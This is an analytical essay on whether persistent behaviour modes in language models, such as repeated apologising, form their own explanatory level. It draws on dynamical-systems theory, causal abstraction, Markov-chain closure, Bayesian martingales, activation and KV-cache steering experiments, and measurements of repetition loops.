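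Haken's slow variables offer a different reason to recognise a level. A simple pair of equations shows how a few quantities can come to have a law of their own. Let s be a slow variable and f a fast one, with

ds/dt = a·s − s·f

df/dt = −k·f + s²

where k is large and a is close to zero. The fast variable settles almost immediately at s²/k. Substituting this value into the first equation gives

ds/dt = a·s − s³/k

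and f has disappeared from the law. If a is negative, s always returns to zero. If a is positive, zero is unstable and s moves to one of two stable values, √(ak) or −√(ak). The critical point is a = 0. Close to it, s changes so slowly that f has time to keep up, which is why Haken's principle applies there.

In Kelly's analogy, s stands for mode occupancy and f for the token probabilities. The analogy can't hold literally, because the next word of an apology depends on the puzzle, the language and the grammar of the sentence so far, as well as on how apologetic the model is. For Kelly's purposes, it would be enough for occupancy to determine how likely the mode is to continue, whatever else differs between the texts.

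Slow variables are in some tension with weak emergence, because the substitution above is the kind of shortcut that weak emergence rules out. If someone derived an exact slow law for apologies from Gemma's weights, we would no longer have to simulate the tokens, and the persistence of apologies would no longer be weakly emergent in the strict sense.

The tension goes away if researchers discover the law by observation. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which live cells survive only if exactly three neighbours are alive. Starting patterns soon collapse into a few small patterns that stay still or oscillate. People learned this by watching many runs, but they still have to simulate a particular run to find out which small patterns it leaves. Similarly, a trajectory level could have reliable laws about how long modes last, while researchers would still have to generate a particular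 reply to see what it will be.

### Mechanisms and dynamical models

Kelly also appeals to an influential 2000 paper on mechanisms by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. He says that approaches of this kind emphasise that we cannot derive higher-level descriptions from lower-level ones, but this reading is doubtful. In that paper, lower-level things are components of the mechanism that produces the higher-level phenomenon. A clock's gears would therefore be one level below the clock even if we could derive everything the clock does from them.

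By this standard, generation easily qualifies as its own level, because the system that generates text has the network, the sampler and the growing text as parts, and the network has attention heads as parts. A mode is a pattern in what the whole system does, not one of its parts. So the system has its own level, but we still don't know whether an explanation of its behaviour should mention modes.

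The philosopher Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that some systems are best explained by their dynamics. His example was the centrifugal governor, which James Watt used to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged, weighted arms. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close a valve that admits steam. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens. The angle of the arms and the speed of the engine continuously affect each other, whereas another device might measure the speed, calculate the error and adjust the valve in separate steps. Van Gelder thought that equations relating angle and speed explained the governor better than any algorithm could, and suggested that the same might be true of thinking.

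In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed that a dynamical model explains something only if its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the mathematical dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations. The model of the governor easily meets this condition because its variables describe real arms and a real engine.

They thought that a well-known model of finger movements, by Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz, did not. People who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, suddenly switch to a mirror-image movement when they speed up. If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

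dφ/dt = −a·sin φ − 2b·sin 2φ

where b/a falls as the movement gets faster. The mirror-image movement (φ = 0°) is always stable, but the parallel one (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a is above 1/4. Someone who has switched to the mirror-image movement will not switch back on slowing down, because that movement is stable at every speed. This is close to what Kelly hopes to find in language models, with a sudden threshold and a mode that is easier to enter than to leave. Yet for Kaplan and Craver the model only describes the switch, because its variables do not stand for the parts of the nervous system that produce it.

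A law about mode occupancy could face the same complaint. Kelly treats the probe that measures occupancy as a useful instrument, without assuming that it reveals one definite internal state. He has good reason to be cautious, since a 2025 study he cites found that sparse autoencoders trained separately on identical data had only about 30% of their features in common. But under Kaplan and Craver's condition, a law about the probe's reading explains nothing unless the reading corresponds to something that plays a causal role in the network. Kelly partly accepts this, since he wants researchers to validate the probe by intervening on the model. A follower of van Gelder could reply that a law explains a switch between modes if it correctly predicts when the switch will happen and what would prevent it, but showing that the law does this also requires interventions.

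### Interventions at the right grain

According to the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second. This usually leaves several candidate causes, some more detailed than others. Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that we should choose the one that is proportional to its effect. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too broad, because it would not have pecked at a blue one.

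This reasoning sometimes favours modes. Suppose Gemma follows one apology with another. If any apologetic text in the same place would have led to a second apology, the apologetic mode is a better cause than the exact words. But if replacing "sorry" with "I regret" would have prevented the second apology, the mode is too broad. The best cause also depends on which effect we want to explain. Whether another apology follows may depend only on the mode, while the choice of the next word depends on much finer details of the same text. Proportionality could therefore justify using modes to explain persistence without making them the right level for explaining everything about a reply.

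For this to work, putting the model in a polite mode must also have a definite effect. There are many ways to make a reply polite, and some may last longer than others. Similarly, raising total cholesterol has no definite effect on the heart, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol rises.

Causal abstraction turns these ideas into a test for neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, proposes it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability. A researcher writes a simple causal model and a map from the network's activations to the model's variables. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the activations.

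Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it begins by adding the first two. We run it on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6, then replace the activations that should hold 1 + 2 in the first run with those that should hold 4 + 5 in the second. If we are right, the first run's output will change from 6 to 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted output. For a trajectory level, the simple model would consist of modes and the probabilities of moving between them. Experimenters would set the language model's mode by changing its activations, let it continue generating text, and compare how often later modes occurred with how often the simple model predicted them.

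This test is too easy to pass if any map is allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. In its experiments, non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random weights. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but researchers may then miss information that a network encodes non-linearly. Anyone who claims to have found basins with a flexible probe should therefore try the same procedure on an untrained network. If it finds basins there too, they probably come from the probe.

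### Closure

A description is closed if we can predict its future from its present state without using a more detailed description. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, use this idea to distinguish levels from scales. A scale is a resolution at which we observe a system, while a level is a description that is at least approximately closed. Looking at a thousand tokens instead of one changes the scale, but we still have to find out whether the description at that scale is closed enough to be a level.

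Let x be the full state of a system, φ the rule that takes it to the next state, and π the coarse-graining, which turns each full state into a simpler description. The simpler description is a level if it has a rule ψ of its own such that

π(φ(x)) = ψ(π(x)) for every x

We get the same result whether we let the system take a step and then simplify its state, or simplify its state first and then apply the simpler rule. In a random process, the rules give probabilities for the next state.

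Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed descriptions to software. When a program computes c = a + b, the value of c depends on a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. Their version of closure takes the past into account. If X is the detailed process and Z the coarse one, then Z is informationally closed when

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

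for any length of future. Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. They prove that this is equivalent to what they call causal closure, which means that every detail of X's past that matters to the future of Z already shows up in Z's own past. If X leaves nothing out, we can then control the future of Z as well as possible by acting on Z alone.

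One of their examples is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose neurons are either on or off. The strengths of its connections come from a set of stored patterns, which act as attractors. The input to neuron j is

h(j) = Σ p(j, μ)·Z(μ), with the sum over all stored patterns μ

where p(j, μ) is the state of neuron j in pattern μ and Z(μ) is the overlap between that pattern and the network's current state. The overlaps therefore determine the probabilities of everything that happens next. If a network has thousands of neurons but stores five memories, five numbers predict its future overlaps as well as the states of all the neurons do. Kelly would like mode occupancies to behave in this way. But the overlaps are closed because of the way the connections are constructed from the patterns, and nothing in the training of a language model guarantees an equivalent.

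### A chatbot with three states

A hypothetical chatbot shows how closure can fail. At each turn it is in one of three states: P1 (it has just turned polite), P2 (it has settled into politeness) or R (it is rude). The probabilities of its next state depend only on its current state, so the states form a Markov chain.

| Present state | Next is P1 | Next is P2 | Next is R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, just turned polite | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
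| P2, settled polite | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| R, rude | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Suppose an observer sees only whether the chatbot is polite or rude. The probability that a polite chatbot turns rude at the next turn is 30% in P1 and 5% in P2, so there is no fixed probability for polite turns in general. In the long run, the chatbot spends 5% of its turns in P1, 70% in P2 and 25% in R, so the observer would find that about 6.7% of polite turns lead to a rude one. This average is wrong for both polite states. It would also be different in a short conversation that began rudely, because more of the polite turns would come soon after a rude one.

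If both exit rates were 0.1 instead, P1 would lead to P2 with probability 0.9, and P2 would stay as it is with probability 0.9. A polite chatbot would have a 10% chance of turning rude, however long it had been polite. We could still distinguish P1 from P2, but doing so would not help us predict rudeness.

*Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) notes that John Kemeny and Laurie Snell worked out the general condition in 1963. Grouped states form a Markov chain of their own, whatever state the process starts in, if and only if all the states within a group have the same total probability of moving to any given other group. The probabilities of entering and leaving a group don't have to be equal. The closed version of the chatbot, for example, enters politeness at a rate of 20% and leaves it at a rate of 10%, so we can't use such an asymmetry to determine whether the labels are closed.

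Past labels can sometimes supply information that the current label leaves out. In the original chatbot, a polite turn right after a rude one is always P1, and any later polite turn is P2. The current label fails the one-step test used by Atay and colleagues, but the labels satisfy the definition used by Rosas and colleagues, which lets us use their entire past.

A small change makes the labels fail that definition too. Suppose R leads to P1 or P2 with probability 0.1 each, and P1 stays in P1 with probability 0.7 instead of moving to P2. An observer who sees only the labels would estimate the chance of turning rude at 17.5% on the first polite turn, 9.5% if five more polite turns follow, and 6.1% if ten do. The true chance is still either 30% or 5%, and no amount of label history can show which.

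Even a constant exit rate does not prove closure. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with four equally likely states, where states 1 and 2 have the label A and states 3 and 4 have the label B. From state 1 or 3, the chain moves to 1 or 2, and from state 2 or 4, it moves to 3 or 4, with equal probability in each case. The sequence of labels looks like tosses of a fair coin, yet anyone who knows the full state can predict the next label with certainty.

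A researcher would therefore have to collect many different contexts with the same label, generate many continuations from each, and check whether the exit rates agree, rather than only count transitions in transcripts. This is practical with a language model because researchers can restart it from any text.

The rates are unlikely to agree exactly, so we also need to measure the discrepancy. One measure Atay and colleagues suggest is the largest error across the states of interest. For the original chatbot, the best single exit rate by this measure is 17.5%, which is wrong by 12.5 percentage points in both polite states. The average loss of information, however, is small. If we know only the current label, our uncertainty about the next one is about 0.45 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning whether a polite chatbot is in P1 or P2 reduces this by only about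 0.02 bits on average, because P1 is rare. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will relapse just after being corrected cares about P1 in particular.

Closure also has limits as a test. A single label that applied to every text would be closed but useless, and Rosas and colleagues point out that a description that keeps only random noise would pass too. They deal with such cases by comparing the simplest machine that could predict each description. For these two, that machine has only one state. Their theory also assumes that the statistics of a process stay constant over time, whereas a reply starts from a prompt and its context keeps growing. They acknowledge that applying the theory to data from large systems is not straightforward.

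Closure also differs from Kelly's demand for new questions. *Emergence* (2025), which discusses emergence across the sciences, describes the relation between closure and novelty as unclear. In the chatbot example, the words "polite" and "rude" raise the same questions in every version, but the current label has a fixed exit rate in only one, so closure can change while the questions stay the same.

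The original chatbot also has a simple form of path dependence, because the chance that its politeness will end depends on how recently the politeness began. In a real model, Kelly would count path dependence in favour of a trajectory level. By the standard of closure, path dependence shows that the labels omit a variable, and it counts against them until someone adds that variable. Here the variable is whether the politeness has settled, and adding it gives each label a fixed exit rate again.

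## Can conditioning alone produce thresholds, asymmetry and path dependence?

Kelly looks for three signs of basins: modes that are harder to leave than to enter, exits that happen suddenly once a push is strong enough, and resistance that depends on how the model reached its current state. He argues that conditioning on the text so far would produce none of them. If conditioning can produce all three, finding them in an experiment would not show that we need a trajectory level.

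### The asymmetry coefficient

To measure how hard a mode is to enter and leave, Kelly starts with a probe trained to recognise it. The probe's reading at generation step t is the occupancy, O(t), which we can take to run from 0 to 1. He then fixes a threshold τ, such as 0.5, above which the model counts as being in the mode. The entry resistance, R_in, is the length of the shortest steering vector that takes the occupancy above τ within a set number of tokens. The exit resistance, R_out, is the length of the shortest vector in the opposite direction that takes it back below τ. The asymmetry coefficient is their ratio:

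A = R_out / R_in

If a model needs a push of 3 to start apologising and a push of 6 to stop, A is 2.

Kelly actually writes A(M, γ), where M is the mode and γ is the strength of the steering (unrelated to the γ in the belief-dynamics formula). This is confusing because each R is already the smallest strength that works, so once we have found both, there is no strength left to choose. The notation would make sense if researchers steered with equal strength in both directions and compared the effects. Kelly mentions alternatives of this sort, such as the shift in probability or the number of tokens before the transition, and expects them all to agree on which direction is harder.

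Kelly uses the coefficient to compare four explanations of why modes last. Under conditioning, they last because of the tokens already in the context. Under training asymmetry, they last because alignment training rewarded the model more for entering modes such as refusal than for leaving them. Under autoregressive inertia, they last because the model's own output feeds back and reinforces a pattern. Trajectory dynamics, Kelly's own hypothesis, explains persistence in terms of basins. In his predictions below, "scale" seems to mean the size of the model.

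| Account | Entry | Exit | A | Effect of scale | Path dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Smooth | Smooth | About 1 | None | None |
| Training asymmetry | Smooth | Smooth but harder | Above 1 only for modes shaped by alignment training | Depends on training | None |
| Autoregressive inertia | Asymmetric | Gradual decay | Above 1 | Weak | None once contexts match |
| Trajectory dynamics | Smooth | Sudden, past a threshold | Above 1 for all kinds of mode | Non-linear | Yes |

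Kelly's table gives conditioning and inertia separate rows, though it is hard to see why. A model that conditions on its own output already has the feedback loop that Kelly calls inertia, so a defender of conditioning can claim both sets of predictions. A value of A above 1 would therefore not refute conditioning, even by Kelly's table. His prediction that conditioning gives a value near 1 is also doubtful in itself.

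### Asymmetry without a basin

A model could start apologising in every sentence after reading three apologies in a row, and stop after reading five plain sentences in a row. The text always shows which of these happened last, so the model can follow this rule by conditioning each token on the whole context. Its behaviour still has sharp thresholds and is asymmetric, because the apologies take three sentences to start and five to stop.

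Conditioning in the bare sense therefore implies nothing about how entry compares with exit. To predict that A is about 1, Kelly has to assume that entry and exit follow the same gradients, in opposite directions, in the probabilities that models actually learn.

Bigelow and colleagues' belief-dynamics formula makes this idea precise. It gives the log-odds of a mode as a·m + b + γN^(1−α), where m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples of the mode in the context. For a given text, steering by −m exactly cancels steering by m, so Kelly is right that the gradients match. But he compares a push applied before the mode is established with one applied afterwards, when the text has changed.

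With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1.4 and α = 0.5, the log-odds of the mode are −4 before it appears and −4 + 1.4 × 10, or +10, after 100 sentences in it. If the probe measures the probability of the mode and τ is 0.5, the model crosses the threshold when the log-odds reach zero. Entering the mode then takes a push of 4 and leaving it takes a push of 10, so A is 2.5, although the formula contains no basin. Neither Kelly nor Bigelow and colleagues make this calculation, which takes a formula fitted to examples that researchers supplied and applies it to sentences that the model wrote itself.

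| Strength of push | Occupancy when entering | Occupancy when leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The table shows much the pattern Kelly expects from a basin. The first 2 units of entry steering raise occupancy by ten percentage points, while the first 2 units of exit steering lower it by 0.03 points. Exit steering seems to do almost nothing up to a strength of 6, and then occupancy collapses between 8 and 12. Both columns follow the same S-shaped curve, and leaving looks more sudden only because the model starts further from the steep part.

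The coefficient also changes as the model writes. For a mode with negative b, the formula gives

A = (γN^(1−α) + b) / (−b)

With the same values, A is 0.4 after 16 sentences in the mode, about 1 after 33 and 2.5 after 100. An experimenter could therefore find a mode easy or hard to leave, depending on when the exit push comes. Kelly's alternative measures do not always match the ratio. For example, a push of 14 takes the log-odds from −4 to +10 on entry and from +10 to −4 on exit, so the shift in probability is the same size in both directions, even though A is 2.5.

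These figures assume that steering has a linear effect on the log-odds, and a steering strength of 10 is well outside the range where Bigelow and colleagues found one (at most −3 to 3). However, the value of a does not affect A, and if a were 4 instead of 1, the same exit would need a strength of only 2.5. There is also a hint of the asymmetry in their results, because when the context held many examples of a persona, the model kept giving answers that fitted it at every steering strength within the linear range. But with τ at 0.5 or a little higher, a model steered so hard that its answers were close to chance could look like one leaving the persona.

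The coefficient can also miss basins. Suppose a marble can rest in either of two equally deep dips with a symmetrical ridge between them. Leaving one dip means entering the other, and the same push is enough in both directions, so A is 1 even though there are two basins. Many of the neutral modes that Kelly wants to test have an opposite, as formal writing does in informal writing. If we measure entry into formal writing from a long stretch of informal text, the push that counts as entry for one mode counts as exit for the other. The two coefficients are then reciprocals, so they can't both be above 1. They could be only if entry started from text established in neither mode, and Kelly does not specify the starting point.

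### How an ideal reader of its own text settles

So far the text has been given in advance, but during generation each sentence the model writes changes the probabilities for the next. Suppose an ideal Bayesian model assumes its text comes from one of two writers. The apologetic writer apologises in 80% of sentences and the plain writer in 20%. Let P be the probability that the text comes from the apologetic writer.

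If P is 0.5, the next sentence has an even chance of being an apology. An apology raises P to 0.8 and a plain sentence lowers it to 0.2, so the average is still 0.5. If P is 0.8, there is a 68% chance of an apology, which raises P to 0.94, and a 32% chance of a plain sentence, which lowers it to 0.5. The average is again 0.8. The same holds for any two writers. If p(s) is the model's probability for the next sentence s, and c is the apologetic writer, the average of P after the next sentence is

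Σ p(s) · [P · p(s | c) / p(s)] = P · Σ p(s | c) = P, with the sums over all sentences s

P is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a martingale confined between 0 and 1 must eventually settle at some value. P has to settle at 0 or 1, because at any value in between, the next sentence would move it again. Since the average of P over many runs never changes, the share of runs that end at 1 must equal its starting value. The polite chatbot that turned out to be a pretender in 10% of conversations was an example.

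In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) apply the same reasoning to any sequence in which the order of the items is irrelevant. Their items are units such as whole documents or question-and-answer pairs, because the order of words matters. The calculation with two writers holds even if the order of sentences matters, but it requires that the model be an exact mixture of the two and that the writers remain distinguishable however long the text gets.

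Steering fits this picture because, in Bigelow and colleagues' account, it changes the prior, so a steered mixture is still a mixture. Suppose an established mode has log-odds of +10 and we apply exit steering that subtracts 8. The probability of the mode drops to 0.88 at once. If the steering stays on, 88% of runs then settle back into the mode and 12% leave for good. With exit steering of 12, only 12% remain. Any single run ends up clearly in or out of the mode, even though the average over runs changes smoothly with steering strength.

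Kelly could reasonably call the two end states attractors, but we derived them from next-token probabilities using Bayes' rule, without assuming a landscape. Finding such attractors in an experiment would show that the vocabulary of basins is useful, but not that conditioning fails to account for them.

### Whether real models settle this way

Real models only approximate the ideal. Falck and colleagues tested the martingale property by giving models 50 tosses of a possibly biased coin and having them continue the sequence. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more of them drifted outside it. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the ideal in the main comparison. This may be partly because small errors accumulate. If a model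 has a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps.

In a later experiment, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026, *From Drift to Coherence*) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all its earlier answers in the context. Because there were only a few possible answers, they could calculate the model's exact probabilities instead of estimating them from samples. The average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. When the researchers started the context with five independently sampled answers, most of this early drift disappeared.

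Kim and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop is responsible. If the model strongly favours one answer, its record soon fills up with that answer, and if several are plausible, the record is mixed. Either way, the variety in the record shapes how varied the model's next answers are, and after a few entries this is enough to hold the probabilities steady. A model can therefore settle on a single habit or on a mixture, such as apologising in 60% of its sentences.

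A steady average does not prove that the martingale property holds. If runs that started above 50% tended to rise and runs that started below it tended to fall, the average could stay the same while every run moved in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for this by measuring how well a model's earlier belief predicts the change in that belief. For an ideal reasoner, the slope of this relationship is zero. A positive slope would mean that strong beliefs tend to get stronger, so modes that were already likely would win more often than their starting probability warrants. That would rule out ideal conditioning, but it would still be a fact about how the model conditions on text.

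How much these departures matter depends on what we want to explain. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models fail the strict tests but measure how much predictive accuracy they lose as a result. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 symbols whose order carried no information, and compared the models' predictions for the next symbol with those of an ideal Bayesian learner. The models did worse by only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction, which is close to ideal for a single symbol. But the losses add up over a sequence, and an error of 0.02 bits at each of a thousand steps would come to 20 bits. The researchers also supplied the sequences themselves, so their figures do not measure how far a model drifts when its own output becomes its input.

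These experiments support the general idea that a model's own text can stabilise its behaviour. They do not confirm the exact prediction that each mode becomes dominant at a rate equal to its starting probability, and none of them used ordinary long replies.

### What "matched" can mean

Kelly's test for path dependence compares runs that reach the same state by different routes, under what he calls "matched-context conditions".

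Suppose first that "matched" means the two contexts are identical, token for token. A language model with fixed weights, unaltered activations and the same sampling settings will give the same next-token probabilities for both. Adding the same token to both contexts keeps them identical, so the following probabilities also match. By the chain rule, every possible continuation then has the same probability in both runs, and any steering we apply to both will have the same effect. Neither conditioning nor trajectory dynamics can produce path dependence here, so the "Yes" in Kelly's table must refer to something else.

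He presumably means contexts that differ in wording but give the same probe reading. If so, conditioning also predicts path dependence, because the reading leaves out much of what the text contains. With the same invented values as before, a model that has written 51 sentences in a mode has log-odds of about 6, and one that has written 100 has log-odds of 10. The probe reads 0.998 for the first and more than 0.999 for the second, and an experimenter would probably treat these readings as a match. But the push needed to exit the mode is 6 for the first model and 10 for the second.

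Measuring the log-odds more precisely would remove this difference, but there could be others. One text might contain an instruction to apologise and the other only a long run of apologies, yet their log-odds could be equal when the steering begins. The plain sentences the steered model writes might count more against the run of apologies than against the instruction. The two modes would then end at different rates, much as new politeness in the three-state chatbot was easier to end than settled politeness.

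### Steering that stays in the cache

Identical texts guarantee identical futures only if nobody has edited the key-value cache. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) edited it to make small models reason step by step. They used pairs of prompts, one with worked examples that included the reasoning and one with examples that gave only the answer, and averaged the difference in the keys and values at the last token. After a model had read a new question, they added this difference once to the stored keys and values of a single token, at every layer, and then let the model generate normally. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 83.1% to 85.6% on a set of science questions but fell from 76.3% to 75.8% on a set of arithmetic problems.

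Ordinary steering can leave a similar trace. As Belitsky and colleagues note, a vector added at one layer affects all the layers above it and, through them, later tokens. The keys and values that those upper layers compute for a steered token stay in the cache after the steering stops. This matters for Kelly's test, because a researcher who steers a model into a mode and then measures how hard that mode is to leave does so with an altered cache. A model that reads the same text without steering could be easier to move out of that mode.

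A researcher can find out how much of the resistance comes from the cache by rebuilding it:

1. Steer the model into the mode, let it write a few hundred tokens, and stop the steering.
2. Save the text and keep a copy of the cache.
3. Run the unsteered model over the saved text from the beginning, which produces a new cache determined by the text alone.
4. Apply the same series of exit pushes to both versions and compare the weakest push that works.

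Apart from rounding errors, any difference must come from the earlier steering. After the rebuild, the text is the only record of how the model entered the mode. If two texts with the same probe reading still differ in resistance, the difference must come from their wording. Conditioning allows this kind of path dependence, and an unedited model has nowhere other than the text to store its history. Path dependence through the old cache would be an exception to the claim that the text determines what comes next, but it occurs only when a researcher intervenes, so it cannot explain why an ordinary chatbot keeps apologising.

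### Kelly's replies

Kelly foresees three objections to his test, and two of his replies depend on whether the exit is gradual or abrupt. He accepts that curved probabilities could make a mode harder to leave without any basin, but he expects the resistance to change smoothly in that case, whereas a basin should resist up to a threshold and then give way abruptly. But experimenters can test only a limited number of strengths. If a were 4 in the worked example, exit pushes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would give occupancies of 0.998, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002, and a graph with only these points would make a smooth curve look like an abrupt drop.

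He replies similarly about inertia, which he expects to cause a gradual decline in occupancy as steered text accumulates. For an ideal mixture of two writers, average occupancy over many runs does not decline after the initial drop, while individual runs either return to the mode or leave it, sometimes within a few sentences. Researchers therefore need to examine individual runs as well as averages. Even then, a single abrupt exit would not show whether the cause was a basin or feedback through the text. A long delay followed by a sudden exit, repeated at a predictable point across runs, would be harder to explain with the simple mixture.

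The remaining objection is that alignment training might have made refusal or apology unusually persistent. Kelly responds by beginning with neutral modes, such as verbosity or formality, which that training did not deliberately reinforce in one direction. This is a sensible control for training asymmetry, but it does not control for accumulated text, because a long formal passage makes another formal sentence more probable whether or not anyone trained the model to be formal.

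### A repaired test

Most of these problems have practical solutions. Researchers should compare log-odds instead of occupancies. Many probes compute a weighted sum and then convert it to a number between 0 and 1, so researchers can use the sum as the log-odds, though they should check that it tracks how often the model's continuations stay in the mode. They should also find the range over which steering changes the log-odds in proportion to its strength, and discard results where steering merely makes the output incoherent.

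Entry and exit should also start at equal distances from zero. In the worked example, the mode begins at −4 and reaches about +4 after 33 sentences. If researchers measure exit at that point, the formula predicts that a push of 4 is enough in either direction and that the entry and exit curves are mirror images. They could repeat the comparison at distances of 2 and 6, in contexts chosen to match, and test several strengths near the expected crossing point to avoid mistaking a steep curve for a jump.

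The researchers should include neutral modes and state the starting text for entry into each mode. For pairs such as formal and informal writing, it would be best to start from text established in neither mode. Before every exit push, they should rebuild the cache from the text and keep the original cache for a separate comparison.

If the curves are mirror images, the apparent asymmetry came from unequal starting distances, and the log-odds formula is enough. If leaving a mode still takes a stronger push than entering it, the formula is missing something, such as a mechanism that counteracts steering once a mode is under way. That result would not refute conditioning in the bare sense, which is compatible with any set of next-token probabilities, but its defenders would need a new compact law. A law about modes and thresholds might then be better, provided it also predicted results for texts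 and steering strengths the researchers had not used to fit it.

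## Experiments on persistence and recovery in generated text

Nobody seems to have published a test with matched pushes in both directions, but several groups have measured how long patterns last in generated text and what ends them. The simplest pattern is a phrase that a model repeats word for word, for which we can calculate the exact chance that the model stops repeating it.

### Leaving a repetition loop

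At low temperatures, language models often repeat the same sentence until they reach the length limit. While such a loop lasts, the text continues in only one way, so the logits at each step are fixed. Farid uses this to work out how likely the model is to leave the loop.

At one step of the loop, let a be the token that continues it, and let Δ(y) be the gap between a's logit and the lower logit of another token y. If we divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z(a)/T), the probability of staying in the loop at that step becomes

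p = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ(y)/T)), with the sum over all tokens y other than a

At low temperatures the sum is small, so the probability of leaving, 1 − p, is almost equal to it. The smallest gaps also contribute far more than the others. Adding up the chances of leaving over all the steps of one cycle therefore gives

r ≈ m · exp(−Δ/T)

where r is the probability of leaving during the cycle, Δ is the smallest gap anywhere in it, and m is the number of exits with that gap. If Δ is 2 and there is one such exit, the model has a 1.8% chance of leaving per cycle at T = 0.5, but only a 0.03% chance at T = 0.25.

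Chemists know this formula as the Arrhenius law, which relates the rate of a reaction to the temperature and the energy barrier that molecules must cross. Farid therefore calls the smallest gap the loop's barrier. Taking logarithms gives log r = log m − Δ/T, so a graph of log r against 1/T should be a straight line with slope −Δ.

Farid tested this on GPT-2 Small and on Pythia-160M, an open research model with 160 million parameters. Each model continued 40 short prompts for 320 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. For each model, 37 of the 40 continuations ended in a loop, typically 22 or 23 tokens long. The median difference between the slope and the measured barrier was 6.9% in the 22 GPT-2 loops suitable for the comparison and 5.7% in 21 Pythia loops. When he sampled continuations at random, they left the loops at about the rates he had calculated.

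The softmax guarantees this agreement at low enough temperatures, whatever the logits are, so the measurements are mainly useful for showing how low the temperature must be. At around T = 0.5, generation can leave through many tokens besides the nearest competitor, and a calculation that allows only one exit overestimates the temperature needed to leave by a median of 37% in GPT-2.

### How the barrier grows

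The size of the barrier depends on what the model has learned, not on the softmax. Each repetition makes the next one more probable, so a loop becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. In GPT-2, the median barrier was only 0.36 during a loop's second cycle, but it had reached 2.33 by cycle six and 3.63 by cycle twenty. If the loop had a single exit and T = 0.5, the rise from 2.33 to 3.63 would cut the chance of leaving from about 0.9% to 0.07% per cycle.

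Whether a model can stay in a loop forever depends on how the barrier continues to grow. If it rose by a fixed amount each cycle, the chance of leaving would shrink so quickly that the model might never leave. If it levelled off, the chance of leaving would stay small but roughly constant in later cycles, and the model would be certain to leave eventually. Farid found that a levelling-off curve was the best fit for 21 of 36 GPT-2 loops and 26 of 37 Pythia loops. The median ceilings were 4.2 for GPT-2 and 3.6 for Pythia.

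No loop in these models is therefore permanent if generation continues without limit, though many outlast a reply of ordinary length. Once the barrier has reached its ceiling Δ∞, the probability of surviving N more cycles is about exp(−N·r). Setting this to one half gives the temperature at which the model is as likely to stay as to leave:

T½ ≈ Δ∞ / ln(mN / ln 2)

This temperature falls slowly as N grows. In GPT-2, its median was 0.67 for a single cycle and 0.40 for 1,024 cycles. Any apparent threshold temperature for leaving a loop therefore depends on how long the experimenter waits.

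Farid also compared four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. As model size increased, the median ceiling rose from 3.0 to 4.8 and T½ for 16 cycles from 0.43 to 0.64. The larger models were harder to free from loops but wrote coherent text over a wider range of temperatures. These models are very small by current standards, and the results come from a single-author preprint.

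The exact calculation also has a narrow scope. Farid gave 18 arithmetic problems to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. At T = 0.2, the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words but never fell into an exact loop. It ran out of tokens on 13 of the 18 problems. Gemma's apologies are more like this than exact repetition.

### Trying to break the loop

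If the barrier analysis is right, it should help developers prevent loops. To test this, Farid built three controllers for GPT-2. One raised the temperature whenever a loop began. At a base temperature of 0.3, it reduced the share of texts that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%, but 94% of its texts were still repetitive compared with human writing. Another deleted the loop back to its first token, ruled that token out and sampled again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive.

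The remaining controller adjusted the temperature after every token, based on how repetitive and how improbable the recent tokens were. Depending on the run, 21% to 83% of its texts were coherent, compared with 82% when the temperature was fixed at 0.8.

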